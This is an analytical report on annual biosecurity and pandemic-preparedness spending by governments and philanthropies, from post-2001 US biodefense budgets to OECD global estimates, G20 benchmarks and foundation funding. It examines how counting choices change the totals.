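# Annual spending on pandemic preparedness and biosecurity by governments and philanthropies

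## What counts as biosecurity spending, and what was spent before 2020

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect or limit disease outbreaks, whether they arise naturally, from a laboratory leak or from a deliberate release. It includes vaccine research, drug stockpiles, disease surveillance, hospital planning, laboratory safety and efforts to stop states and terrorists from getting biological weapons. Published estimates of what governments and philanthropies spend on it each year range from tens of millions of dollars to more than $200 billion.

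The estimates differ mainly because their compilers count different things. For fiscal year 2017 (October 2016 through September 2017), the health policy research organization KFF, in *The US Government and Global Health Security*, put funding for the main US programs against outbreaks abroad at $402 million. For the same year, *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) put US government funding for "health security", which also covers chemical and nuclear threats, at about $12.9 billion. It assigned around 13% of that, or roughly $1.7 billion, to biosecurity programs against bioterrorism. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, uses an estimate of $17 billion for US biodefense, the government's term for its programs against biological threats.

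There is no official total for U.S. federal biosecurity spending. Watson and Watson found no systematic federal accounting of biosecurity programs. Neither Congress nor the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, officially tracked them as a whole. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) lists biodefense activities at 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution, and the commission believed there could be more. Anyone who wants a total has to read through agency budget documents, pick out programs and decide how much of each to count.

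### The choices behind a total

Programs with several purposes are the hardest to count. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases runs a biodefense research program that funds work on countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment), but also basic immunology that is useful against many other diseases. An analyst can count such a program whole, leave it out or estimate a share. Estimating a share would be most accurate, but budget documents often give no basis for one, and the main American counts mostly include programs whole. 80,000 Hours made a different kind of adjustment in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*. It put current spending "in the billions per year", then marked this down to about $1 billion because the money was not perfectly allocated. The organization calls the adjustment a guesstimate, and the result reflects a judgment about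 how useful the spending is, so it does not measure the amount spent.

The military spends some money developing vaccines that civilians could use and some buying protective gear for soldiers. The gear belongs in the total if the total is meant to cover the whole federal biosecurity effort, but not if it is meant to cover only protection of the public.

When an outbreak occurs, Congress usually passes an emergency supplemental, a one-time sum outside the regular budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense gives $7.7 billion for H1N1 influenza in 2009, $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014 and $1.1 billion for Zika in 2016. A supplemental can far exceed the regular preparedness budget in the year it passes. KFF found core US funding for global health security almost flat between FY2006 ($390 million) and FY2017 ($402 million), apart from a $1 billion spike for Ebola in FY2015. KFF's Ebola figure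 is far below $5.4 billion because KFF counted only the main global health security programs. Adding emergency money to regular budgets can also count the same dollars twice. For example, the government paid for part of the Zika response by redirecting funds from existing biodefense programs.

Spending figures also depend on the stage of the budget they come from. A request is what the president asks for, enacted funding is what Congress makes law, and actual spending is known only later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) recorded a request of $6.74 billion for FY2008 and an estimate of $6.46 billion after Congress had acted. That gap is only 4%, but it can be much wider for a single program or a large new proposal.

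Finally, some sums cover several years. A reader of *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that it treated $88.2 billion as the yearly US biosecurity budget. The White House had requested that sum for use over five years, or about $17.6 billion a year, and a request does not guarantee funding. The reader calculated that correcting this cut the US share of government biosecurity spending worldwide from 90% to about 25%.

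### Counting biodefense after the anthrax letters

Modern US biodefense budgets date from the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores went through the mail weeks after the September 11 attacks. Federal funding against biological weapons rose from $1.3 billion in FY2001 to $5.0 billion in FY2002, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Most of the increase went to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose portion grew from $324 million to almost $3 billion.

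Researchers at what became the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore tracked US federal biodefense funding in a series of articles, originally titled "Billions for Biodefense". The tenth, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* by Sell and Watson (2013), covers fourteen fiscal years. Sell and Watson counted civilian programs at nine departments and agencies if the programs were solely about biodefense or had significant biodefense goals. They excluded general disaster programs with no biodefense in their mission or project description, money only for pandemic influenza, and military programs with no civilian application.

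The series leaves out pandemic influenza, so it does not measure spending on pandemic preparedness, although people often use it that way. Inclusion also depends partly on how an agency describes a program, so the total can change when the programs themselves have not. Sell and Watson warn that agencies had merged some biodefense programs into larger budget lines, which made funding look higher than it was.

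| Fiscal year | Total, $ billions | Without Project BioShield | Solely biodefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005, combined | 24.37 | 20.98 | 6.36 |
| 2006 | 5.84 | 5.84 | 0.67 |
| 2007 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 0.65 |
| 2008 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 0.61 |
| 2009 | 8.18 | 6.00 | 2.78 |
| 2010 | 5.65 | 5.65 | 0.44 |
| 2011 | 5.73 | 5.73 | 0.56 |
| 2012 | 5.56 | 5.56 | 0.48 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5.86 | 5.86 | 0.52 |
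| 2014 (request) | 6.69 | 6.44 | 0.84 |

The bulge in 2009 comes from how the series counts Project BioShield, a federal program that buys countermeasures for civilians. In 2004 Congress gave the program a reserve of $5.6 billion to last ten years. Sell and Watson entered that money in the years when the government allocated it: $885 million in FY2004, $2.5 billion in FY2005 and $2.2 billion in FY2009. The purchases were spread over many years, and some never happened. The government cancelled an $879 million contract for an anthrax vaccine and recovered nearly all of the money. Officials also moved about $1.6 billion, in five transfers, from the reserve to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops countermeasures. The series also includes BARDA's annual budgets, so its fourteen-year total of $78.8 billion seems to count some of this money twice. Without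 BioShield, civilian biodefense funding stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from FY2006 to FY2013.

### The FY2014 figure, taken apart

Sell and Watson reported that the president requested $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense in FY2014. The request was more than $800 million above the FY2013 estimate, mainly because of a proposed laboratory for research on animal diseases, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility.

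Of the $6.69 billion, $835 million, or 12%, went to programs solely for biodefense. (One passage of the article gives $853 million, but the tables show that this is a misprint.) The other $5.86 billion went to programs with wider aims. The share solely for biodefense was smaller at the Department of Health and Human Services, at $255 million of $4.1 billion. The department's largest items were $1.33 billion for research on biodefense and emerging diseases, $658 million for state and local preparedness, and $510 million for the national stockpile of medical supplies. All of these would help in a natural epidemic, and much of the research would have some value even if there were never a biological attack.

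The $835 million consisted of $331 million at the Department of Defense, $255 million at Health and Human Services and $250 million at Homeland Security. The biggest single item was the Pentagon's Cooperative Biological Engagement program, at $306 million. Sell and Watson classify it as sole-purpose, meaning that it focuses entirely on deliberate threats to civilians, but they also describe it as supporting public health laboratories overseas and addressing emerging infectious diseases. Moving it to the mixed column would leave $529 million, or 8% of the total. The 12% share was also high by recent standards, compared with under 9% in FY2012, because the request included $250 million for BioShield.

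The $6.69 billion figure is too high for spending that exists because of the threat of biological attack, and $835 million is too low because it counts nothing from the large research and stockpile programs. The true figure is somewhere between them, but the budget documents do not show where.

Not all later writers have kept this distinction clear. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did so when it reported about $5.6 billion for 2012 and added that less than 10% went to programs exclusively about biosecurity. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a 2014 article on drugs and security policy, refers to around $79 billion of investment in civilian biodefense "research" since 2001. That sum matches Sell and Watson's fourteen-year total for all civilian programs, which covers hospital grants and stockpiles as well as research and also includes a year of requested money.

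### From biodefense to health security

Beginning with the FY2015 budget, the analysts changed the series to cover "health security" and sorted programs into five groups: biological, radiological and nuclear, chemical, pandemic influenza and emerging disease, and general preparedness. They added pandemic influenza, which the old series had left out, as well as nuclear and chemical programs unrelated to disease. The biological group now covered programs wholly or mainly about attacks and laboratory accidents, while the large research, stockpile and public health programs moved to general preparedness.

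According to Watson and Watson's summary of the FY2017 edition, more than half of the $12.9 billion went to broad preparedness and response, about 20% to radiological and nuclear threats, 13% to biosecurity, 10% to pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and 3% to chemical defense.

Joining the two series produces a false trend. Comparing $6.69 billion for FY2014 with $12.9 billion for FY2017 makes funding appear to have nearly doubled in three years, while comparing it with the $1.7 billion for biosecurity makes funding appear to have collapsed. Watson and Watson, comparing like with like, expected health security funding to fall by almost $800 million in FY2017 alone. It is safer to compare figures within one edition. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson and colleagues, 2018) revised the actual amounts for FY2010 through FY2017 and added updated figures for FY2018 and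 the request for FY2019, which gives ten years on the newer definition but no equivalent figures for earlier years.

### The arms control count, 2001 to 2009

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation kept a broader tally in the same period, covering 11 departments and agencies and including military programs. It too left out pandemic influenza, and its analysts listed nearly $8 billion of influenza money in a separate table. In the 2008 edition, the total for FY2001 through FY2009 was $57.0 billion, including $8.97 billion requested for FY2009.

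| Fiscal year | Sell and Watson, $ billions | Center for Arms Control | Gap | Gap in Defense Department money alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005, combined | 24.4 | 28.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 5.84 | 6.72 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 2007 | 5.49 | 6.23 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 2008 | 5.46 | 6.46 (estimate) | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 2009 | 8.18 | 8.97 (request) | 0.80 | 1.01 |

From FY2006 on, the difference in how the two counts treat military spending more than accounts for the gap between them. In FY2006, for example, the Center's defense figure included $65 million for individual protective equipment and $238 million for "contamination avoidance". In the earlier years, the Center also counted $1.27 billion for the US Postal Service, which Sell and Watson did not cover. The two counts agree fairly well after adjusting for these choices.

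The Center also changed its method. Its FY2007 edition put the FY2007 request at $8 billion, about $120 million above the FY2006 level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. That implies almost $7.9 billion for FY2006. A year later, the Center put FY2006 at $6.7 billion, after removing chemical and radiological items from the defense figures and moving BioShield money to the years in which Congress provided it.

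According to the Center's FY2007 edition, only 2% of federal biodefense funding since 2001 was for prevention, in the narrow sense of stopping others from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. The next edition put the share at "less than 2%", and the full tables give $874 million out of $48.3 billion, including the FY2008 request. More than half, $503 million, was for a Pentagon program to reduce biological threats, mainly in the former Soviet Union. The rest was for State and Energy Department nonproliferation work, export controls, and rules on who may possess dangerous pathogens.

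People who repeat the 2% should say what it is a percentage of, because one passage in the Center's 2007 report gives the wrong base. It describes the $874 million as less than 2% of *research* funding, but research came to $20.1 billion, so the ratio is 4.4%. The Center's Alan Pearson seems to have used the research comparison at a congressional briefing in June 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*, Pearson showed prevention dropping to about 3% after 2001 and returning to 7% for FY2008 and FY2009. The summary describes the 3% as a share of total biodefense spending, but it matches the Center's tables much better as a ratio to research funding. Prevention received $40 million in FY2001, which is 7% of the $583 million for research, and $90 million in FY2003, which is 3% of the $2.6 billion for research.

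The Center reported in 2008 that prevention funding had more than doubled since FY2007, so the 2% figure does not describe the end of the decade. The figure also leaves surveillance for natural outbreaks out of the numerator and influenza out of the denominator, so it is not the share of pandemic money that went to preventing pandemics.

### What preparedness would have cost

Several bodies also estimated before COVID-19 what adequate preparedness would cost. *Financing for Global Health Security and Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2021 paper by staff of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, collects the main estimates. A 2012 World Bank report projected $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. In 2016, a commission of the National Academy of Medicine estimated $4.5 billion a year for upgrades to public health systems, stronger outbreak capabilities at the World Health Organization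 (WHO), and additional research and development.

Such a figure estimates the cost of reaching a particular standard, so it depends on the standard chosen. After COVID-19 struck, the consulting firm McKinsey put the cost at $70 billion to $120 billion over two years and $20 billion to $40 billion a year after that, though it did not fully publish its methods. A Center for Global Development paper pointed out that countries with high scores on existing measures of preparedness had not always coped well with the pandemic, which suggests that the earlier estimates were based on the wrong standard, or at least an incomplete one.

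Estimates of need and spending figures can therefore cover different things even when they look comparable. The US government's civilian biodefense request for FY2014, at $6.69 billion, exceeds the $4.5 billion that the commission recommended for the world. That does not mean the United States had already met the global need, because the American money went largely to domestic research, stockpiles and state health departments. The commission's estimate covered improvements to public health systems, the WHO and research, much of it on top of what countries already spent. Calculating the shortfall would require knowing what every country was spending on the same activities. Center for Global Development researchers found that domestic preparedness spending in low- and middle-income countries was not well documented, and the global series from the OECD, the WHO and the World Bank that try to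 fill the gap came later.

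## Government spending from COVID-19 to the 2027 budget request

In 2025, the OECD worked with the WHO and the World Bank to produce the main estimate of worldwide spending on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response (PPR) for the G20. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) reports that spending was $113 billion in 2016 and stayed just over $100 billion a year through 2020. It peaked at $267 billion in 2021, then fell to $230 billion in 2022. The panel, a group of health and finance specialists who advise the G20 on paying for preparedness, considers the 2021 and 2022 levels relatively high because COVID-19 money was still flowing into health systems.

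The underlying OECD working paper, *Smart spending to combat global health threats* (Penn, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), tracked a wider category, "global public goods" for health, which combines PPR with research on neglected and infectious diseases. Spending on this category doubled between 2016 and 2022, and PPR was the largest part of it.

### How the world total is made

Few governments have a budget line for preparedness, so analysts have to estimate the spending from other records. They usually use a country's health accounts, standard tables showing who pays for health care, who provides it and what it is for. *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness* (Chawla and Schmunis, 2024) tested this approach for the World Bank in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam, all of which had recently reviewed their preparedness spending by other means. About 60% to 70% of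 spending in the most relevant categories, such as immunization and surveillance, met the WHO's definition of preparedness. The share was 10% to 12% for governance and administration and under 2% for everything else.

Chawla and Schmunis could not get a detailed breakdown this way. Health accounts record all immunization, for example, but the WHO's preparedness standard concerns a delivery system that can respond to new threats. Many countries also lump surveillance with other programs, and some preventive care takes place in hospitals, where the accounts may record it as treatment. Chawla and Schmunis found no equivalent accounts for animal health.

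The world total therefore includes a great deal of ordinary public health spending. Including it is defensible, since a country with no routine vaccination system would struggle to vaccinate anyone in a pandemic, but the $230 billion is not a measure of money set aside for pandemics.

For 2023, figures are available only for OECD members. The OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* reports average spending of $101 per person, down from nearly $140 in 2021. The United States spent the most, at $279, followed by Germany at $209, while Latvia, Mexico and Costa Rica each spent less than $40. The United Kingdom spent more than $200 per person in 2021, and Japan briefly passed $300. From 2013 to 2019, PPR spending per person grew by 2.4% a year, slightly slower than health spending as a whole.

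### Rich and poor countries

The panel reports that high-income countries spent $122 per person on PPR in 2022, compared with $2.60 in lower-middle-income countries and $3.50 in low-income ones. The OECD gives different figures for the same year. *Bridging Financing Gaps for Pandemic Preparedness* (Chalkidou, 2025), a presentation by the WHO's director of health financing, gives a third set, expressed as a share of the economy.

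| Income group, 2022 | Panel, $ per person | OECD, $ per person | Chalkidou, share of GDP | Chalkidou, share from foreign sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 122 | 96 | about 0.2% | – |
| Upper-middle | – | 18 | about 0.2% | – |
| Lower-middle | 2.60 | 5.50 | 0.42% | 45% |
| Low | 3.50 | 3.70 | 0.65% | 64% |

The two sets of per-person figures probably differ because the analysts averaged them differently, giving equal weight either to each country or to each person. When each person counts equally, the United States raises the high-income average and a few populous countries largely determine the lower-middle-income one. In both sets, rich countries spent roughly 25 to 35 times as much per person as the poorest.

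As a share of GDP, the order reverses, with low-income countries spending about three times as much on PPR as rich countries. PPR also made up almost 10% of low-income countries' health spending. Much of this money came from abroad. In Chalkidou's figures, foreign sources paid for 64% of PPR in the average low-income country, and the government paid for only 27%. The World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025) puts the foreign share at nearly 80%. The difference may again depend on whether the figures average countries or pool their money.

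### The United States

The first official total for US biodefense funding comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), which Congress required in the defense authorization act for FY2021. The report lists $12.06 billion enacted for FY2022 and $11.27 billion requested for FY2023, across 16 departments and agencies. Of the FY2022 total, $8.24 billion went to Health and Human Services, $1.32 billion to the Defense Department and $1.16 billion to the US Agency for International Development. OMB attributed the proposed decrease partly to COVID-19 work during the Omicron wave that it did not expect to repeat, and partly to the timing of stockpile contracts.

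The Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute in Washington, estimated about twice as much, roughly $24.3 billion for 2023. 80,000 Hours reports $17 billion for 2019 and $27 billion for 2026. Much of the difference could come from how mixed programs were counted. The budget office asked agencies to estimate what percentage of each mixed program was biodefense and counted only that part. A count that includes whole programs, as Sell and Watson's mostly did, will be far higher. The budget office also left out classified programs, emergency COVID-19 money and $149 million a year in mandatory funding, which does not depend on annual appropriations.

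Both counts are much smaller than the OECD's. Its figure of $279 per person puts US spending on PPR at about $93 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the budget office's total for FY2022. The OECD's figure includes state and private money as well as federal, and it covers routine services such as certain immunization programs. US spending on pandemics can therefore look very high or very low, depending on which reputable estimate is used.

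#### How much goes to prevention

The budget office also sorted the FY2023 request by purpose. Its text puts prevention at 6% of the request, but its table lists $264 million out of $11.27 billion, which is 2.3%. Excluding the $2.9 billion that agencies did not assign to any purpose raises the share only to 3.2%, so the 6% looks like a mistake.

The table's figure is rough too, because when a program served several purposes, the budget office divided its money equally among them, regardless of how much the program spent on each. Some of the unassigned $2.9 billion may also have gone to prevention. Preparedness was by far the largest category, at $5.86 billion.

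#### The $88.2 billion request

The $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested over five years was mandatory funding, separate from the $11.27 billion. Health and Human Services would have received $81.7 billion of it, and the State Department and the Agency for International Development $6.5 billion. The administration's next budget reduced the proposal to $20 billion over five years, but Congress enacted neither version. The $88.2 billion therefore does not count as American spending, although it would have more than doubled the budget office's annual total if enacted.

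#### Cuts proposed, enacted and imposed

The gaps between requested, enacted and spent money grew under the second Trump administration. The president's request for FY2026 would have cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by about 40% and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) by about half. It would also have ended the federal program that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. Congress rejected most of these proposals, and the spending law it passed in early 2026 kept NIH and CDC close to their previous budgets. The $27 billion that 80,000 Hours reports for 2026 fits the enacted amounts better than the request.

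Enacted money did not always reach its recipients. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services moved to take back about $11.4 billion in COVID-era grants, largely from state and local health departments, and a federal court blocked the cancellations in the states that sued. In August 2025 the department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. Budget tables that list only enacted amounts do not show such cancellations. The COVID-era grants were also never part of the budget office's baseline, because they came from emergency appropriations.

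### Falling aid and the Pandemic Fund

Aid for preparedness grew quickly during COVID-19. Chalkidou reports that aid for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response rose by 32% a year up to 2022, while aid for basic and primary health care fell by about 15% a year. Some of the shift may be relabeling, as Chalkidou acknowledges in a slide presentation, because donors could describe vaccination or clinic projects as pandemic work when funding was available for it.

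Total health aid has since dropped. OECD donor governments committed nearly $15 billion in bilateral health aid in 2023, more than half of it from the United States. The OECD projected that health aid would fall 6% in 2024 and a further 14% to 29% in 2025, leaving it 19% to 33% below its 2023 level. In April 2025, WHO calculated a decline of 35% to 40% since 2023, according to Chalkidou. If donors cut preparedness aid in proportion to other health aid, a one-third fall in aid would remove a fifth to a quarter of all PPR spending in low-income countries.

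The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, is the main new institution for filling such gaps. It opened in November 2022, after the G20 panel's first report had recommended raising $10 billion a year for preparedness through such a fund. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion in pledges and awarded $885 million in grants to 47 projects in 75 countries. The grants average roughly $300 million a year, or 3% of the annual sum the panel recommended.

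The fund's supporters point out that each dollar of grants comes with about seven dollars from other sources. Chalkidou lists this as a success but warns that such ratios should be treated as leverage only with evidence that the other investment would not have happened anyway. A government that was already planning a laboratory could count its cost as co-financing. The $885 million is a more reliable figure for what the fund has added.

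Other international lenders have done less. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) found that none of the long-term loans from the International Monetary Fund's Resilience and Sustainability Facility had included pandemic preparedness provisions. Money for the first weeks of an outbreak is also scarce. In June 2026, during an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, the G20 panel's co-chairs called for urgent financing. The National Academy of Medicine's *G20 High-Level Independent Panel on Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* reported that no standing arrangement yet existed to pay for buying, stockpiling and deploying countermeasures against the different Ebola species.

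### How well grounded are the G20 panel's benchmarks?

In 2021 the G20 panel called for at least $15 billion a year in additional international financing. Its 2025 report set three minimum benchmarks:

- $15 billion a year in international financing for regional and global public goods
- 0.1% to 0.2% of each country's GDP for PPR, or $110 billion to $220 billion worldwide, with the $15 billion included
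- 0.5% to 1% of security and defense budgets in the G20 and other high- and upper-middle-income countries, or $12 billion to $25 billion

The $15 billion figure has not changed since 2021, although American prices rose by about a fifth by 2025. In 2021 it was explicitly new money, but the 2025 report recommends $15 billion "in annual investment" without specifying how much of that governments already provide.

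*The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* (Brown, Bell and colleagues, 2024) examined where the original figure came from. The 2021 panel said that it had "triangulated" data from Georgetown University and from CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, and adjusted some estimates after talking to industry experts. The panel did not explain which data it used or how it combined them. Brown and colleagues also found that the main official estimates relied on one another and on the same few sources, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared.

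Brown and colleagues are less convincing when they treat one of the panel's comparisons as a promised return. The panel wrote that a pandemic's cost to government budgets was 700 times the yearly international investment it proposed. Brown and colleagues worked out that the panel probably divided the roughly $10 trillion that governments had spent on COVID-19 by $15 billion. This compares the cost of a rare event with a single year's payment, so it is a poor measure of value for money. But the panel also offered a more modest calculation. If the investments halved both the probability of a pandemic and the cost of any that still occurred, governments would save 8 to 18 times the amount invested over 10 to 20 years. The main weakness of that calculation, as Brown and colleagues note, is that the panel gave no evidence for either halving.

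Both sides have interests here. The Brownstone Institute, an American group opposed to COVID-19 lockdowns, funded Brown and colleagues. CEPI supports the panel's secretariat, its board chair co-chairs the panel, and the panel recommends more money for the rapid vaccine development that CEPI promotes. But WHO researchers had found similar problems with the methods, so that complaint does not depend on Brownstone's politics. *The costs of improving health emergency preparedness* (Clarke, Patouillard and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten cost studies, with estimates from $1.6 billion a year for 139 low- and middle-income countries to $43 billion a year for the whole world, including research. The studies covered such different activities and countries that Clarke and colleagues could not compare them like for like.

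The GDP benchmark has a different problem, which is that the panel based it on what countries have spent, as recorded in the OECD, WHO and World Bank series, rather than on what adequate preparation would cost. The lower end, $110 billion, is about what the world was spending before COVID-19, when the panel says it was largely unprepared. The upper end is slightly less than the world spent in 2022. The panel concedes that $100 billion a year is unlikely to be enough, but a country could meet the benchmark's minimum by returning to 2019 spending levels.

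Many countries would not have to spend more to meet the target of 0.2% of GDP. In Chalkidou's figures, PPR spending in the average country of every income group was already at least that high in 2022, including foreign and private money. Without that money, governments in low-income countries were still spending roughly 0.18% of GDP, if the averages can be multiplied together. Some populous lower-middle-income countries were probably well below the target, since $2.60 per person is only about 0.1% of GDP for the group. A target set as a share of GDP is easiest to meet in the smallest economies, where 0.2% of GDP does not buy much surveillance or laboratory capacity.

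von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Deal?*, object that a uniform percentage ignores differences in risk, population and health systems, and that money for PPR will come out of primary care, clean water and other pressing needs. The fall in aid for basic care gives the second point some support. However, they describe the 0.1% to 0.2% as additional spending, which would make it a much heavier demand. The panel's appendix compares it with total spending.

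Meeting the defense benchmark would require more change, at least in the United States. The Pentagon's FY2023 biodefense request was $1.72 billion, about 0.2% of its $773 billion budget request and less than half the panel's minimum. Von Agris and colleagues could not find clear calculations behind this benchmark either. They also doubt that defense ministries would pay for vaccine factories in countries that might become rivals, which is one of the panel's intended uses for the money.

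## What philanthropies spend

Foundations probably spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, based on a single rough estimate from 2024. That is roughly a twelfth of what the US budget office counted for the federal government alone in FY2022. Four organizations account for more than four-fifths of the estimated total. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave far less than those four in 2024. It matters more than that suggests because it focuses on the worst possible pandemics and its giving has since grown about fivefold.

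### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and their foundation, Good Ventures, and is the largest funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. It began funding biosecurity around 2015. In April of that year it gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, later renamed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, according to the panel's page on the reference site Longterm Wiki.

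Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its fund page. The organization's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports annual amounts of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by early September. Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 amounts from the $260 million total leaves about $165 million for earlier years, or about $18 million a year. That average would be closer to $22 million if the total excludes a separate research program, for which Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* lists 16 grants worth more than $36 million.

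All of these figures count money when it is awarded, even if it is paid later. In November 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $4 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops defenses against catastrophic pandemics. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* shows that the grant covers three years, so much of the money counted in 2024 was for later work. When awards are growing quickly, as in 2026, payments will lag well behind them.

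The public grant list is also incomplete. A version of Open Philanthropy's list that ends in March 2025 shows 25 grants worth $34.4 million, going back to 2023. At most about $18 million of this dates from 2024, judging by the grants' order and the award dates that Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* gives for the latest ten, but the organization now reports $30 million for that year. Some grants reach the database months late and others never appear. A reader of a spreadsheet of effective altruist funding that Jacco posted on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that the database might be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 grants on catastrophic risks.

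Five grants make up more than two-thirds of the money on that list:

- $6.53 million to the Council on Strategic Risks
- $5.12 million to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank
- $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense
- $4 million to SecureBio for general support
- $3.43 million to SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material

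Some earlier grants were larger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the successor to the UPMC center that tracked US biodefense budgets, received $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. That center, the commission and the Council on Strategic Risks have all published counts of US biodefense programs or spending. As a result, much of what outsiders know about biosecurity funding comes from groups with the same donor. The shared donor makes their counts less independent of one another than they look, though not necessarily wrong, and anyone can check them against budget documents.

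### How the $1 billion estimate was made

Open Philanthropy also paid for the main estimate of philanthropic spending, which a contract researcher posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. The researcher spent about 40 hours on the project, called it "scrappy" and said the views were not Open Philanthropy's.

The author began with 22 search terms, including "bioterrorism", "influenza" and "antimicrobial resistance", and combined each with words such as "grant" and "foundation". They compiled a list of more than 100 foundations by reading the first five to ten pages of Google results for each search and checking who funded well-known biosecurity organizations.

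The author used annual reports and grant databases to make a low and a high guess at each foundation's annual biosecurity spending, and usually took the midpoint. The low guess included only grants that clearly qualified, while the high guess used a looser standard. The author entered $50,000 for each foundation that seemed to spend almost nothing. The author did not separate awards from payments, because most foundations report only one or the other.

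| Funder | Low, $ millions | High, $ millions | Estimate, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust | 374 | 374 | 374 |
| Gates Foundation | 194 | 462 | 328 |
| CEPI | 27 | 327 | 177 |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 17 | 202 | 109 |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| FluLab | 26 | 37 | 32 |
| Open Philanthropy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Skoll Foundation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 3 | 34 | 19 |

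The low guesses for all funders add up to about $780 million and the high guesses to about $1.6 billion, with a midpoint of $1.2 billion. Gates, CEPI and Novo Nordisk account for more than 90% of the gap between these totals, so better data on those three would improve the estimate far more than finding more small foundations.

The author then made a top-down estimate, starting from worldwide health philanthropy. Five methods put this at between $46 billion and $300 billion a year, with an average of about $130 billion. The author assumed that 1% of the average went to biosecurity, which gives $1.3 billion, and treated that as an upper limit. The final estimate of about $1 billion is roughly the midpoint between this limit and the $780 million. The author was about 70% confident that the true figure lay between $500 million and $2 billion.

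The author saw good agreement between the two methods, but the second gives too wide a range for their agreement to be strong evidence. Applying 1% to the lowest and highest figures for health philanthropy gives $460 million and $3 billion. The 1% was also based partly on a mistake about the US budget. The foundation-by-foundation count is better evidence, although it may be too high because the author often counted whole infectious disease programs. The author thought this could have inflated the result by 20% to 30%.

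### Does CEPI belong in the total?

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, is a nonprofit, but most of its money comes from governments. Donors to its 2022 fundraising round pledged about $1.5 billion for a five-year program, including $150 million each from the Gates Foundation and Wellcome.

CEPI's spending is given as a range because Gates money could be counted twice, once when the foundation gave it to CEPI and again when CEPI spent it. The low figure assumes complete overlap, and the high figure assumes none. A larger problem, which this adjustment does not address, is that CEPI also spends government money, which is not philanthropy. The money CEPI receives from foundations should already appear in those foundations' own rows, so CEPI should add almost nothing to a total for philanthropy.

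Removing it lowers the midpoint from $1.2 billion to $1.0 billion and the range to roughly $750 million to $1.3 billion. The headline figure of $1 billion therefore still holds, but not for the reason the author gave.

### The 4% for the worst pandemics

The author also estimated that about 4% of the philanthropic money, or roughly $40 million a year, went to priorities connected with global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), which are biological events severe enough to threaten civilization.

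The author assumed that each large funder spent equal amounts on every area it named as a priority. A reader later found that the spreadsheet had not divided each funder's total by its number of areas. After the correction, the largest categories were rapid vaccines ($309 million), disease surveillance ($205 million) and research on how pathogens cause disease ($197 million). The estimate for priorities related to global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs) fell from $42 million to $38 million.

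An independent source estimated philanthropic funding for work on antimicrobial resistance at $200 million to $230 million. The original spreadsheet gave $135 million and the corrected one gives $114 million, so fixing the arithmetic moved the result further from the only independent estimate. The equal-split assumption probably explains the gap.

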